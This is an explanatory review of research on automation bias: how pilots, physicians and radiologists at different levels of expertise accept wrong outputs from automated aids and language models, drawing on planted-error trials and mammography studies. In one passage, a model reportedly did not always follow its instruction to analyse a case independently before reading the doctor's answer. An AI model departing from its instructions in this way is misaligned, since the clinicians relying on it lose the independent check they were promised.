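# Whether domain experts are also misled by fluent but wrong AI outputs

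## What it means for an expert to be misled, and how it is measured

People judge the answers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in at least two settings. Developers pay raters to score answers, and use the scores to train their models and to report how good the models are. Doctors, lawyers and programmers also judge answers at work when they decide whether to act on them. In both settings, people often approve answers that are well written but wrong.

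One proposed check is to have lay people and specialists judge the same answers, and to treat the specialists' verdict as close to the truth. If lay people approve an answer that specialists reject, its wording probably persuaded the lay raters. The check works to the extent that specialists catch the errors that lay raters miss. If a wrong answer misleads both groups, their verdicts agree and the error goes unnoticed.

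### The terms

A domain expert is someone with professional training and practice in the subject of the answer being judged. Researchers use different criteria for expertise, such as a licence, years of practice or a job. Expertise is specific to a subject, so a radiologist judging an answer about a contract is a lay person. A fluent error is a wrong answer that resembles a right one in wording, structure and confidence, such as a tenfold mistake in a drug dose within an otherwise sound and orderly paragraph.

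Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and neglect evidence against it. The term comes from cockpit research in the 1990s, and writers on AI now use it too. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, attributes harms to this bias ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI output that is right. Both terms describe what a person did, not why. A reviewer who approves a false answer is over-relying on the AI whether they were rushed, trusted it, or had no way to tell the answer was wrong.

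A rater tier is a group of raters at one level of expertise, such as lay people, trainees or specialists. In a stratified comparison, several tiers judge the same answers so researchers can see where raters approve of wrong answers or reject correct ones.

### Not checking, missing the error, and having no way to know

An expert may accept a wrong answer because they didn't check it. Another expert may check it and still miss the error, even with the contradicting evidence in view. In other cases, the expert has no way to find the error because the answer rests on data they cannot see, or on an argument too long or too advanced for them to follow. More time and better pay might prevent the first kind of failure, but they would help less when an expert overlooks the evidence and not at all when the expert cannot check the answer.

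Most studies count accepted errors, which does not distinguish between these cases. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found a way to separate the first two. They taught 56 engineering students to run a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, and all of them passed a test on it. In the main session, 14 students diagnosed faults on their own, and the other 42 had an automated aid that displayed a diagnosis for each fault. The researchers warned these 42 that the aid was not perfect and told them to check it every time. After diagnosing 18 faults correctly, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

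Each reading in the simulation stayed hidden until a participant clicked on it, so the researchers had a record of which ones each participant had opened. Seven of the eighteen had not opened all the readings they needed, while the other eleven had. Participants who caught the error spent longer on the readings that did not fit, but those who missed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right.

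In a second experiment, with 88 students, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and asked what the participant had just seen. Eleven had accepted it. Six of them had not checked the diagnosis completely. Four had looked at everything but could not report it correctly, and three of them remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when the flow had been much lower. The remaining participant had seen the contradiction and could describe it, but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason.

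The numbers are small, and the participants were trained students, not professionals. Still, the results suggest that signs of diligence don't prove that a rater checked an answer, since a rater may open every source behind it without verifying any of it.

Such errors can also have causes other than carelessness. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) argue that what looks like complacency often results from making decisions under uncertainty, and depends on the case, the operator's skill and the design of the aid. Someone who has seen a machine be right eighteen times has some reason to doubt their own reading when the two conflict.

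The experiment ruled out the third failure, because participants could reach everything they needed with one click, and people without the aid almost always found the fault.

### The arithmetic of approval

The approval rate, written A, is the share of answers that a group of raters accepts as correct. It depends on the answers as well as on the raters. Let p be the share of answers that are correct, h the share of correct answers that the raters approve, and f the false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that they approve. Correct answers contribute p·h to the total and wrong answers contribute (1−p)·f, so

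A = p·h + (1−p)·f

Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are correct, and that lay raters and experts both accept 95% of the correct ones. Lay raters also accept 60% of the wrong answers, while experts accept 20%.

| | Lay raters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved (h) | 95% | 95% |
| False-acceptance rate (f) | 60% | 20% |
| Approval rate (A) | 84.5% | 72.5% |
| Answers both wrong and approved, out of all answers | 18% | 6% |
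| Wrong answers among those approved | 21.3% | 8.3% |

The experts approve 72.5% of answers, which is close to the 70% that are correct. This is partly luck, because the 6% of all answers they wrongly approve are partly offset by the 3.5% they wrongly reject. If a developer uses the experts' verdicts as reference answers, which are treated as true when scoring raters or models, 60 wrong answers in every thousand are recorded as correct.

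When h is the same in both tiers, the gap between the approval rates is (1−p) times the difference between the two false-acceptance rates, which is 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percentage points. The gap therefore measures the experts' ability to catch errors only relative to that of lay raters. It would close if experts came to miss as many errors as lay raters do, even if the answers did not improve. It can also widen if experts are more suspicious of correct answers but catch no more errors. If they approve only 85% of the correct answers, their approval rate drops to 65.5% and the gap grows to 19 points.

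An approval rate alone is weak evidence of how often experts are misled, because it depends on three unknowns: the share of answers that are wrong, how often experts accept correct answers, and how often they accept wrong ones. For example, an approval rate of 72.5% can result when half the answers are wrong and experts accept 95% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones (0.50 × 0.95 + 0.50 × 0.50).

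### What an experiment has to include

To show that AI misled someone, researchers need errors they already know about. They can plant mistakes, called seeded errors, and measure how often raters catch them, or they can use questions whose answers they have established independently. Without known errors, they cannot calculate f, and a rise in approval could mean either better answers or more gullible raters. The reference answers must also be independent of the raters, because a panel of experts that both supplies the reference answers and judges the AI's answers has a false-acceptance rate of zero by construction.

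A comparison group that works without AI is just as necessary, because people also make mistakes unaided. In the life-support experiment, 43% of the aided participants got the critical fault wrong, compared with 7% of the unaided. Without the figure for the unaided group, a reader could attribute all of the aided group's errors to the difficulty of the fault.

A study also needs a group, or a set of cases, in which the AI advice is correct. If all the advice is wrong, a participant who distrusts all machines gets a perfect score, and under-reliance looks like skill. Including correct advice also lets researchers weigh the errors against what people gain by following the system. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a test of software that warns of unsafe prescriptions, found that incorrect support led participants into errors, while correct support sharply reduced them.

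Few studies meet all these conditions. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) uses the term "signal" for a result from a trial that lacks the comparison its inference needs, and treats it as able only to suggest a hypothesis. Sánchez also warns against a common shortcut, which is to infer from a model's accuracy that clinicians reason more accurately when they use it. That inference doesn't hold, so researchers have to measure the clinicians with and without the system.

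### Pilots and control rooms

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, two psychologists who worked with NASA, studied the errors people make with automated aids long before chatbots. They distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong directive from the aid, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid gave no alert.

Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simple flight task. Half had an aid that told them when to act, and half had only their instruments. The researchers told the aided group that the aid could fail but the instruments were always right. The aid gave no alert for six events that required one, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. In six other events, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and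 the aided students obeyed an average of 3.92 of these directives. Over all hundred events, though, the aided group did better, with an average of 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. Decision aids commonly have the same mixed effect in medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) note in *Automation bias* that most research shows better overall performance with the aids, but that researchers often fail to recognise the new errors the aids introduce.

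*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports parallel experiments on students and commercial pilots. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes the best-known result, which comes from simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. In flight, the alerting system displayed a false fire warning, and virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that this warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

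The effect of a false alarm is easier to judge when pilots who use automation are compared with pilots who work without it. In a separate study that Aviation Today reports, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment. A 2001 study by Sarter and Schroeder, described by Manzey and colleagues, had a better design. Pilots dealt with in-flight icing with no aid, with accurate advice and with inaccurate advice. They made more correct decisions with accurate advice than with no aid. With inaccurate advice they did worse than with no aid, even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted what the aid displayed. Inaccurate advice did more harm when the aid recommended an action than when it only identified the kind of icing.

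Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this literature in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in both individuals and teams. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Their findings are the strongest reason from before modern AI to doubt that expertise alone protects people. The findings apply only partly to chatbots, because the aids in these studies produced short warnings and diagnoses rather than pages of reasoned prose, and the pilots and operators had instruments to check them against. An expert reading a long AI answer often has no equivalent check, which could make errors harder to catch, but also doesn't have to respond to an alarm within seconds.

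Several of the experiments tried to reduce the bias, with mixed success. Skitka found no significant difference in either kind of error between students working alone and students working in pairs. Telling participants to verify every directive did not help, nor did displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut commission errors, in which participants obeyed wrong directives, from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that professional pilots who felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, while accountability imposed by the experimenters had no significant effect. The first result may only reflect that careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable.

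Seeing the aid fail had a larger effect. In the second life-support experiment, 9 of the 44 participants who had never seen the aid fail followed its wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen one wrong diagnosis at the start. The latter group's stated trust in the aid gradually rose again as it kept working correctly, but they still checked almost everything.

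## Physicians given wrong diagnoses by ChatGPT

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues in Lahore, Pakistan, planted errors in diagnostic advice from ChatGPT and offered the advice to doctors. Their randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later appeared in *NEJM AI*. The trial resembles the cockpit experiments, except that the doctors had a written recommendation instead of an alarm and could choose not to read it.

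The 44 participants had an MBBS, the local equivalent of an American MD, and were fully or provisionally registered with the Pakistan Medical and Dental Council. All had completed 20 hours of AI literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could use their usual reference sources and a recommendation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the recommendation, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors.

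Half of the doctors had access to GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. The other half worked on the same cases, but the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

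For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Three other physicians, who did not know which group each doctor was in, scored the answers.

| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
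| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

Under the scoring rules in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), another registration of the trial, doctors receive two points for the best top diagnosis and one for a reasonable alternative. The 76.1% is therefore an average score, not the share of cases that doctors got right.

These averages cover all six cases, although the advice differed in only three. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the 14-point difference reflects a loss of about 28 points per case with a planted error. The loss would be larger among doctors who read the faulty advice. But 28 points is too high if doctors who noticed one error also began to distrust the correct recommendations. Scores varied more in the group with planted errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), as expected if the errors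 misled only some doctors.

### Harm from wrong advice, or the loss of right advice

Let N be the score that doctors would get on a case without AI, R their score with right advice, and W their score with wrong advice. The trial compared R with W, and that difference has two parts:

R − W = (R − N) + (N − W)

The difference in scores between doctors given right advice and those given wrong advice combines the help from right advice with the harm from wrong advice. The trial cannot separate the two because no group worked without AI. Suppose doctors scored 85 with right advice and 57 with wrong advice, which is roughly what a 28-point loss implies. If unaided doctors would have scored 57, the wrong advice did no harm and the doctors who received it only missed out on help, whereas an unaided score of 85 would mean the whole difference was harm.

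An earlier trial by the same team suggests that doctors may lose a lot of help when AI advice is wrong. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025, doctors scored 71.4% with access to a language model and 42.6% with conventional resources alone, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Each planted error in the later trial seems to have lowered scores by about as much. The figures from the two trials can't be subtracted from each other, since doctors with unaltered AI advice averaged 71.4% in one and 84.9% in the other, so the cases, the doctors or the scoring must have differed. Still, the later trial shows only that doctors did worse with wrong recommendations than with right ones, not that they would have done better with no AI at all.

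A more direct sign of over-reliance is how often doctors give the same wrong diagnosis as the AI, compared with how often they make that mistake unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) made this comparison with 13 board-certified family doctors in Spain. The doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, using cases the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. An assistant built on GPT-4o generated suggestions during every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only 140, chosen at random. The researchers did not plant the assistant's errors.

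The doctor's first diagnosis matched the assistant's wrong suggestion in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) when the suggestion was visible and 19 of 47 (40%) when it was hidden. The adjusted difference was 17 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so it could be due to chance. The assistant helped overall. Doctors included the right diagnosis among up to three in 74.6% of consultations with it, compared with 62.3% without it. In the easiest quarter of cases, they did 7.7 points worse with it, though this result comes from an exploratory analysis. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

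Physicians also defer to wrong advice from people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases.

### Right advice that doctors do not use

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found signs of the opposite problem, that physicians make too little use of good AI output. In late 2023 they gave 50 licensed American physicians, about half of them still in specialist training, an hour to work through up to six case vignettes. Physicians using GPT-4 and conventional resources had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using conventional resources alone. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 by itself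 scored 92%.

Under-reliance may not explain this result, because the doctors may never have seen good answers from GPT-4 to reject. They wrote their own prompts without any training, whereas the researchers refined the prompt for the model-alone test over several rounds. The score also rewards more than a correct diagnosis. Everett and colleagues, describing the same scheme, say the final diagnosis earns at most two of its 19 points. A model can therefore gain points over doctors by listing the findings for and against each diagnosis more completely.

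GPT-4 is now several generations old, and later trials have found clearer benefits. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) used a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its own assessment with the doctor's and comment on disagreements. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026) gave doctors GPT-5's suggestions on difficult kidney cases. Three quarters of its 97 participants were kidney specialists.

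| Trial | Measure | Without AI | With AI | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Reasoning score | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| The earlier Lahore trial | Reasoning score | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above doctors with AI |
| Everett and colleagues | Reasoning score | 75% | 85% (AI first), 82% (doctor first) | 87% in the results, 90% in the abstract |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Right diagnosis among three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

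Doctors have also scored higher on questions of treatment and follow-up when using GPT-4. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians worked on five such cases, and half of the physicians used GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review, reports that this group scored 6.5 points higher. They also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may account for part of the difference.

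The nephrology trial has the best evidence of under-reliance, because its results did not depend on how doctors prompted the model. Each doctor in the AI group first answered alone, then saw a fixed suggestion from GPT-5 and could revise their answer. In 178 instances, the doctor's first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these answers and left the other 93 wrong. A doctor who always copied GPT-5 would have scored 77.1%, compared with the group's 57.5%, but would also have accepted all its errors.

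Wrong suggestions seem to have done little damage. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after the doctor saw an incorrect suggestion. But about a quarter of all first answers in the AI group were right, so the 69 are probably nearly all the right ones, including those where GPT-5 was right too. If so, wrong suggestions misled doctors more often than once in 69 times. The doctors could also list three diagnoses, so they could add a wrong suggestion without dropping the right answer.

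Bad advice can thus make doctors less accurate in one setting, even though doctors in another can reject good advice. The nephrologists had chosen an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them less likely to change their minds, whether the AI was right or wrong.

### Training, and the order of advice

AI-literacy training did not make the doctors in Lahore immune to planted errors. As Sánchez notes, every participant had taken the training, so the trial cannot show whether it helped or whether untrained doctors would have lost, say, 14 points or 30.

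Comparing the American trial with the earlier Lahore trial can't isolate the effect of training. The untrained American doctors gained 2 points from a language model, and the trained doctors in Lahore gained 27.5. Bentegeac and colleagues take the larger gain as evidence that preparation matters. But the Americans scored 74% without AI and the doctors in Pakistan 42.6%, so the doctors in Pakistan had much more room to improve. The earlier Lahore trial also had no untrained group for comparison. A proper test would randomly assign doctors to training or none, then give both groups right and wrong advice.

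Familiarity with chatbots has no clear effect in the existing data. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, doctors who used chatbots more than once a month gained 5 points from GPT-4, while the others gained nothing, but the confidence interval for the frequent users' gain ran from −7 to 16. The nephrology trial found no difference by frequency of use, though it was too small to rule one out.

Another possible remedy is to have doctors form their own opinion before they see the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics, describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first, especially when it came with an explanation from a language model.

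Deferring to the AI helps when its advice is good, however. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who could consult the AI from the start scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who answered before consulting it, although the two groups' overall scores did not differ significantly. The AI's advice was mostly sound, and the researchers planted no errors in it. Having doctors answer first to protect them from wrong advice may therefore also reduce how much they benefit when the advice is right.

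The doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. The system's instructions required the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. If the model bases its analysis on a doctor's mistaken answer, its agreement is not independent confirmation.

### A traffic light for doubtful advice

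In a second trial with planted errors, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a way to direct doctors' attention to the cases that need it. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training were given six vignettes with recommendations from GPT-5.1. This time, three of the recommendations contained significant errors in both groups. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and a red, orange or green light rating each recommendation.

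The rating was the average confidence of three language models. According to the registration on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, they were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 also gave the advice, so only two of the three were independent of the model being rated. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if all three confidence scores were 100%, and orange otherwise.

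Doctors with these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those without (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Both groups faced the same planted errors, so the comparison is cleaner than the first trial's and is evidence that the cues helped. A constant reminder to verify made no difference in Skitka's flight experiments, whereas the light in this trial changed from case to case. But the doctors received both cues together, so it is unclear which one worked. The overall score also combines two possible benefits, rejecting wrong advice more reliably and using right advice better. And because the trial had no group without AI, it is unknown whether doctors with the cues did better than they would have done alone.

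The light depends on the three models making different mistakes. Suppose that each model fails to notice a given kind of error one time in five. If their failures are independent, all three miss it together in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of cases. If they always fail on the same cases, they miss it together in 20%. The same holds for averages. If each model's rating has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the variance of the average is

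σ²(1 + 2ρ) / 3

With no correlation, averaging three ratings cuts the variance to a third. With perfect correlation it achieves nothing.

A doctor may therefore see a reassuring colour on a wrong answer. Suppose the benchmark accuracy is 90%. If the models rate a faulty recommendation at 40%, 60% and 80%, the average is 60% and the light is red. If all three have learned the same outdated treatment rule, they might rate it at 98%, 99% and 100%. The light is then orange, as it would be for a sound recommendation with the same ratings. If all three rate it at 100%, the light is green.

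Planted errors are a favourable test of such a system, because the models may be able to diagnose the case correctly themselves and so give the altered recommendation a low rating. When GPT-5.1 makes a wrong recommendation in ordinary use, the same model that made the error supplies a third of the rating. The other two models may have learned from much the same medical literature. If a case misleads all three, a doctor with the light could be worse off than one without it, because a green signal is one more reason not to check.

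## Radiologists of different experience shown wrong AI readings

Studies of medical imaging offer the clearest comparisons between levels of expertise, because researchers can show trainees and specialists the same scan with the same wrong AI reading. Most of the systems in these studies give a category or mark the image, whereas ChatGPT gave the doctors in Lahore written recommendations. The studies therefore show how far readers defer to a wrong AI result, but not whether fluent prose makes them defer more. Radiologists can also check the result against the scan, as the pilots could with their instruments.

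### Wrong categories on mammograms

Radiologists grade mammograms, which are X-rays of the breast, on a scale called BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System). Categories 1 and 2 mean the radiologist sees nothing suspicious, and the woman returns to routine screening. Category 3 is for findings that are probably benign but need another scan within months. Categories 4 and 5 are for suspicious findings and usually lead to a biopsy. Experiments often leave out category 0, for incomplete examinations, and category 6, for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed. Mistaking a 1 for a 2 doesn't change the next step, but other errors of one category can lead to an unnecessary biopsy or a missed cancer.

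In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades with a right suggestion | Correct grades with a wrong suggestion | The latter as a number out of 12 |
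|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 |

The three groups were within three percentage points of each other when the suggestion was right, so experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Their average bias score in those cases was 4.0, against 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced.

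A difference like this is easy to overlook when the AI is rarely wrong. With 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the main set, the very experienced readers graded about 71% of the mammograms correctly and the inexperienced readers about 62%. If only 5% had been wrong and the readers had behaved the same way, the figures would have been about 80% and 77%, and a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would have seen little reason to worry about its junior readers.

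The percentages do not apply to hospitals because, as Sánchez points out, the AI was simulated, its error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Like the first Lahore trial, the experiment included no readings without AI, so it cannot show whether wrong AI readings made radiologists less accurate than they would have been alone or only deprived them of the help that correct readings give.

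In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) had 92 radiologists grade both breasts on 15 mammograms, with simulated AI suggestions that were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. The radiologists had to click to see a suggestion. They graded 61% correctly when they didn't click, 78% when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Taken at face value, right suggestions raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 33. But the radiologists chose when to look, so the cases in which they didn't may have been easier than the rest.

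Experience made no significant difference in this experiment, but more than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so the sample may have included few people with the kind of practice that protects against wrong AI readings. Participants who could open a heatmap, a colour overlay showing which areas the AI supposedly found suspicious, did not make significantly fewer errors. Neither did those who watched a video about the pitfalls of medical AI beforehand. The radiologists were wrong in 70% of the cases in which they departed from the AI's suggestion, so disagreeing with it was not a sign of good judgement.

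### Studies in which experience protected more

The strongest evidence that experience helps comes from a study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025). Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 scans. They read each scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI system and once without. On ten of the scans, the system had marked a harmless feature, such as a loop in a vessel, as an aneurysm. These were the system's own errors, not ones the researchers invented.

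Three of the readers were residents (doctors in specialist training) with a year or less in neuroradiology, three were board-certified radiologists, and three were board-certified neuroradiologists. Each group gave 30 ratings of the places the AI had wrongly marked.

| Readers | Certain there was no aneurysm, without AI | The same, with AI | Follow-up MRI scans recommended, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
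| Residents | 63.3% | 23.3% | 9 and 21 |
| Radiologists | 60.0% | 46.7% | 7 and 9 |
| Neuroradiologists | 63.3% | 63.3% | 8 and 6 |

The false marks had no measurable effect on the neuroradiologists, but the residents changed their minds about many places they had confidently called normal without AI. The residents also gained the most from the system, finding 69% of the real aneurysms on their own and all of them with AI.

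Three people are too few to represent a profession, and the method of determining the correct answers may favour the neuroradiologists. Two senior neuroradiologists agreed on the correct reading of each scan, and only one of the 20 patients had undergone the catheter examination that could confirm it. Neuroradiologists who rejected a false mark were therefore also agreeing with colleagues of the same training. Some readers might also have acted on a mark they did not believe. Two radiologists told the researchers that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to follow up a finding the AI had marked even if they doubted it.

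A study more relevant to language models found that experience protected residents, who are earlier in their careers, from being misled by wrong AI estimates. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to write 15 fictional breast-imaging cases, each with an estimated cancer risk and a short interpretation. Two radiologists checked the cases and decided the correct answers. Each case had one version with a sound estimate and one with a wrong estimate, and each of the 20 residents saw only one version of each case.

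Residents in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the AI's risk estimate was sound and 45.3% when it was wrong. Residents in their fourth or fifth year, all of whom had completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose correctly in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases. The largest drop in accuracy came when the AI gave too low a risk for a cancer. The junior residents' accuracy then fell from 92% to 48%, while the senior residents scored 88% with sound estimates and 96% with wrong ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

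Surprisingly, senior residents resisted wrong advice better than the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment. The difference between the tasks probably explains much of this. The residents read a description of the findings, so they didn't have to spot them in an image, and the wrong estimates differed from the sound ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. A resident who knew which findings are suspicious could see from the text that the estimate was wrong, whereas a radiologist looking at a faint shadow has to decide what it is before judging the suggestion. Even so, in 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, the next step still followed the AI.

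Radiographers, who take X-rays and sometimes report on them, were also misled somewhat less than students. For *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) asked 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students to look for abnormalities in X-rays of the arm and hand. Participants answered first without AI, then saw a heatmap, and then the AI's diagnosis. The AI had done well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its wrong diagnoses lowered the students' accuracy by 9.6 points and the radiographers' by 4.3. Its right diagnoses raised the students' accuracy by 13.0 points and the radiographers' by 14.7.

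Every participant answered alone first, so these figures directly measure the harm from wrong advice, but they are imprecise. The 4.3-point loss is based on only 39 final decisions by radiographers, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and more than 40% of participants looked at the X-rays on a phone. Students said the AI's diagnosis had changed their minds in 32.7% of responses, against 19.3% for radiographers, which is a clearer difference.

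Wrong advice did far less damage here than in the mammogram experiments, possibly because the participants, like the doctors in the nephrology trial, gave their own answers before seeing it. Residents also changed little in a study by Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*. Ten residents graded mammograms alone, and four weeks later saw those grades again alongside the output of a commercial AI system. They changed the grade in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. According to Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, when only their confidence changed, the residents gave trust in the AI as the reason 83.4% of the time, rather than a finding they had overlooked. A reader may therefore become more confident because the AI agreed, without looking at the image again.

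*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* found a similar trend in the diagnosis of ear infections, across a wider range of experience. Its index of automation bias, on which values above 1 mean that the AI misleads clinicians, fell from 1.4 among medical students to 0.9 among doctors with at least 11 years of practice. The most experienced doctors were also the least likely to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right, so they were not simply refusing to change their minds.

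### Cancers the AI did not flag

In the experiments so far, the AI usually gave readers a wrong category or mark that they could compare with the scan. An AI can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial system, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the system failed to flag and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged.

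For the 14 cancers the AI did not flag, readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they found) fell from 71% alone to 39% with AI. By contrast, in healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, specificity (the share readers correctly left alone) rose from 21% to 39% with AI.

When the AI gives a wrong warning, the radiologist can look at the place it marked, recognise a harmless feature and dismiss it in seconds. Checking an image with no warning means searching all of it as carefully as if the AI were not there, which is the work the system is meant to reduce. The difference resembles the one between errors of commission and omission in the cockpit experiments.

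Cancer is rare in screening, which makes the problem worse. Suppose that six of 1,000 women have cancer, and that the AI flags five of them along with 95 healthy women. Only 5% of its flags are then right, but 899 of the 900 women without a flag are healthy. Radiologists who work with such a system get constant practice in rejecting its flags and very little evidence that a missing flag can be wrong. Years of practice with a good system may even strengthen the habit of relying on it. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, who wrote that experienced readers used to a reliable system might overlook a decline in its performance after a software update.

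The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, but the change was small. Readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the gaze) per second on the unflagged cancers with AI, compared with 0.47 without it. Another possible explanation for the main result is that readers became less willing to call women back in the second round. They would then have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as they did in these two sets of cases. The study cannot rule this out because all the readers read without AI first, and no group read twice without it.

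The false alarms may also have been weak warnings, because the system marked any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report on a radiology news site, describes a healthy case with three marks, two scored at 35% and one at 10%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something suspicious in that case without AI, and only two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured readers about areas that looked suspicious.

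Older software also made doctors more likely to miss the cancers it failed to mark. Patient Care, a publication for doctors, reported on a study of computer-aided detection, which marks suspicious spots on a mammogram. Of the cancers the software left unmarked, doctors found 37.4% without it and 30.1% with it. For marked cancers, the figures were almost identical (82.7% and 83.1%).

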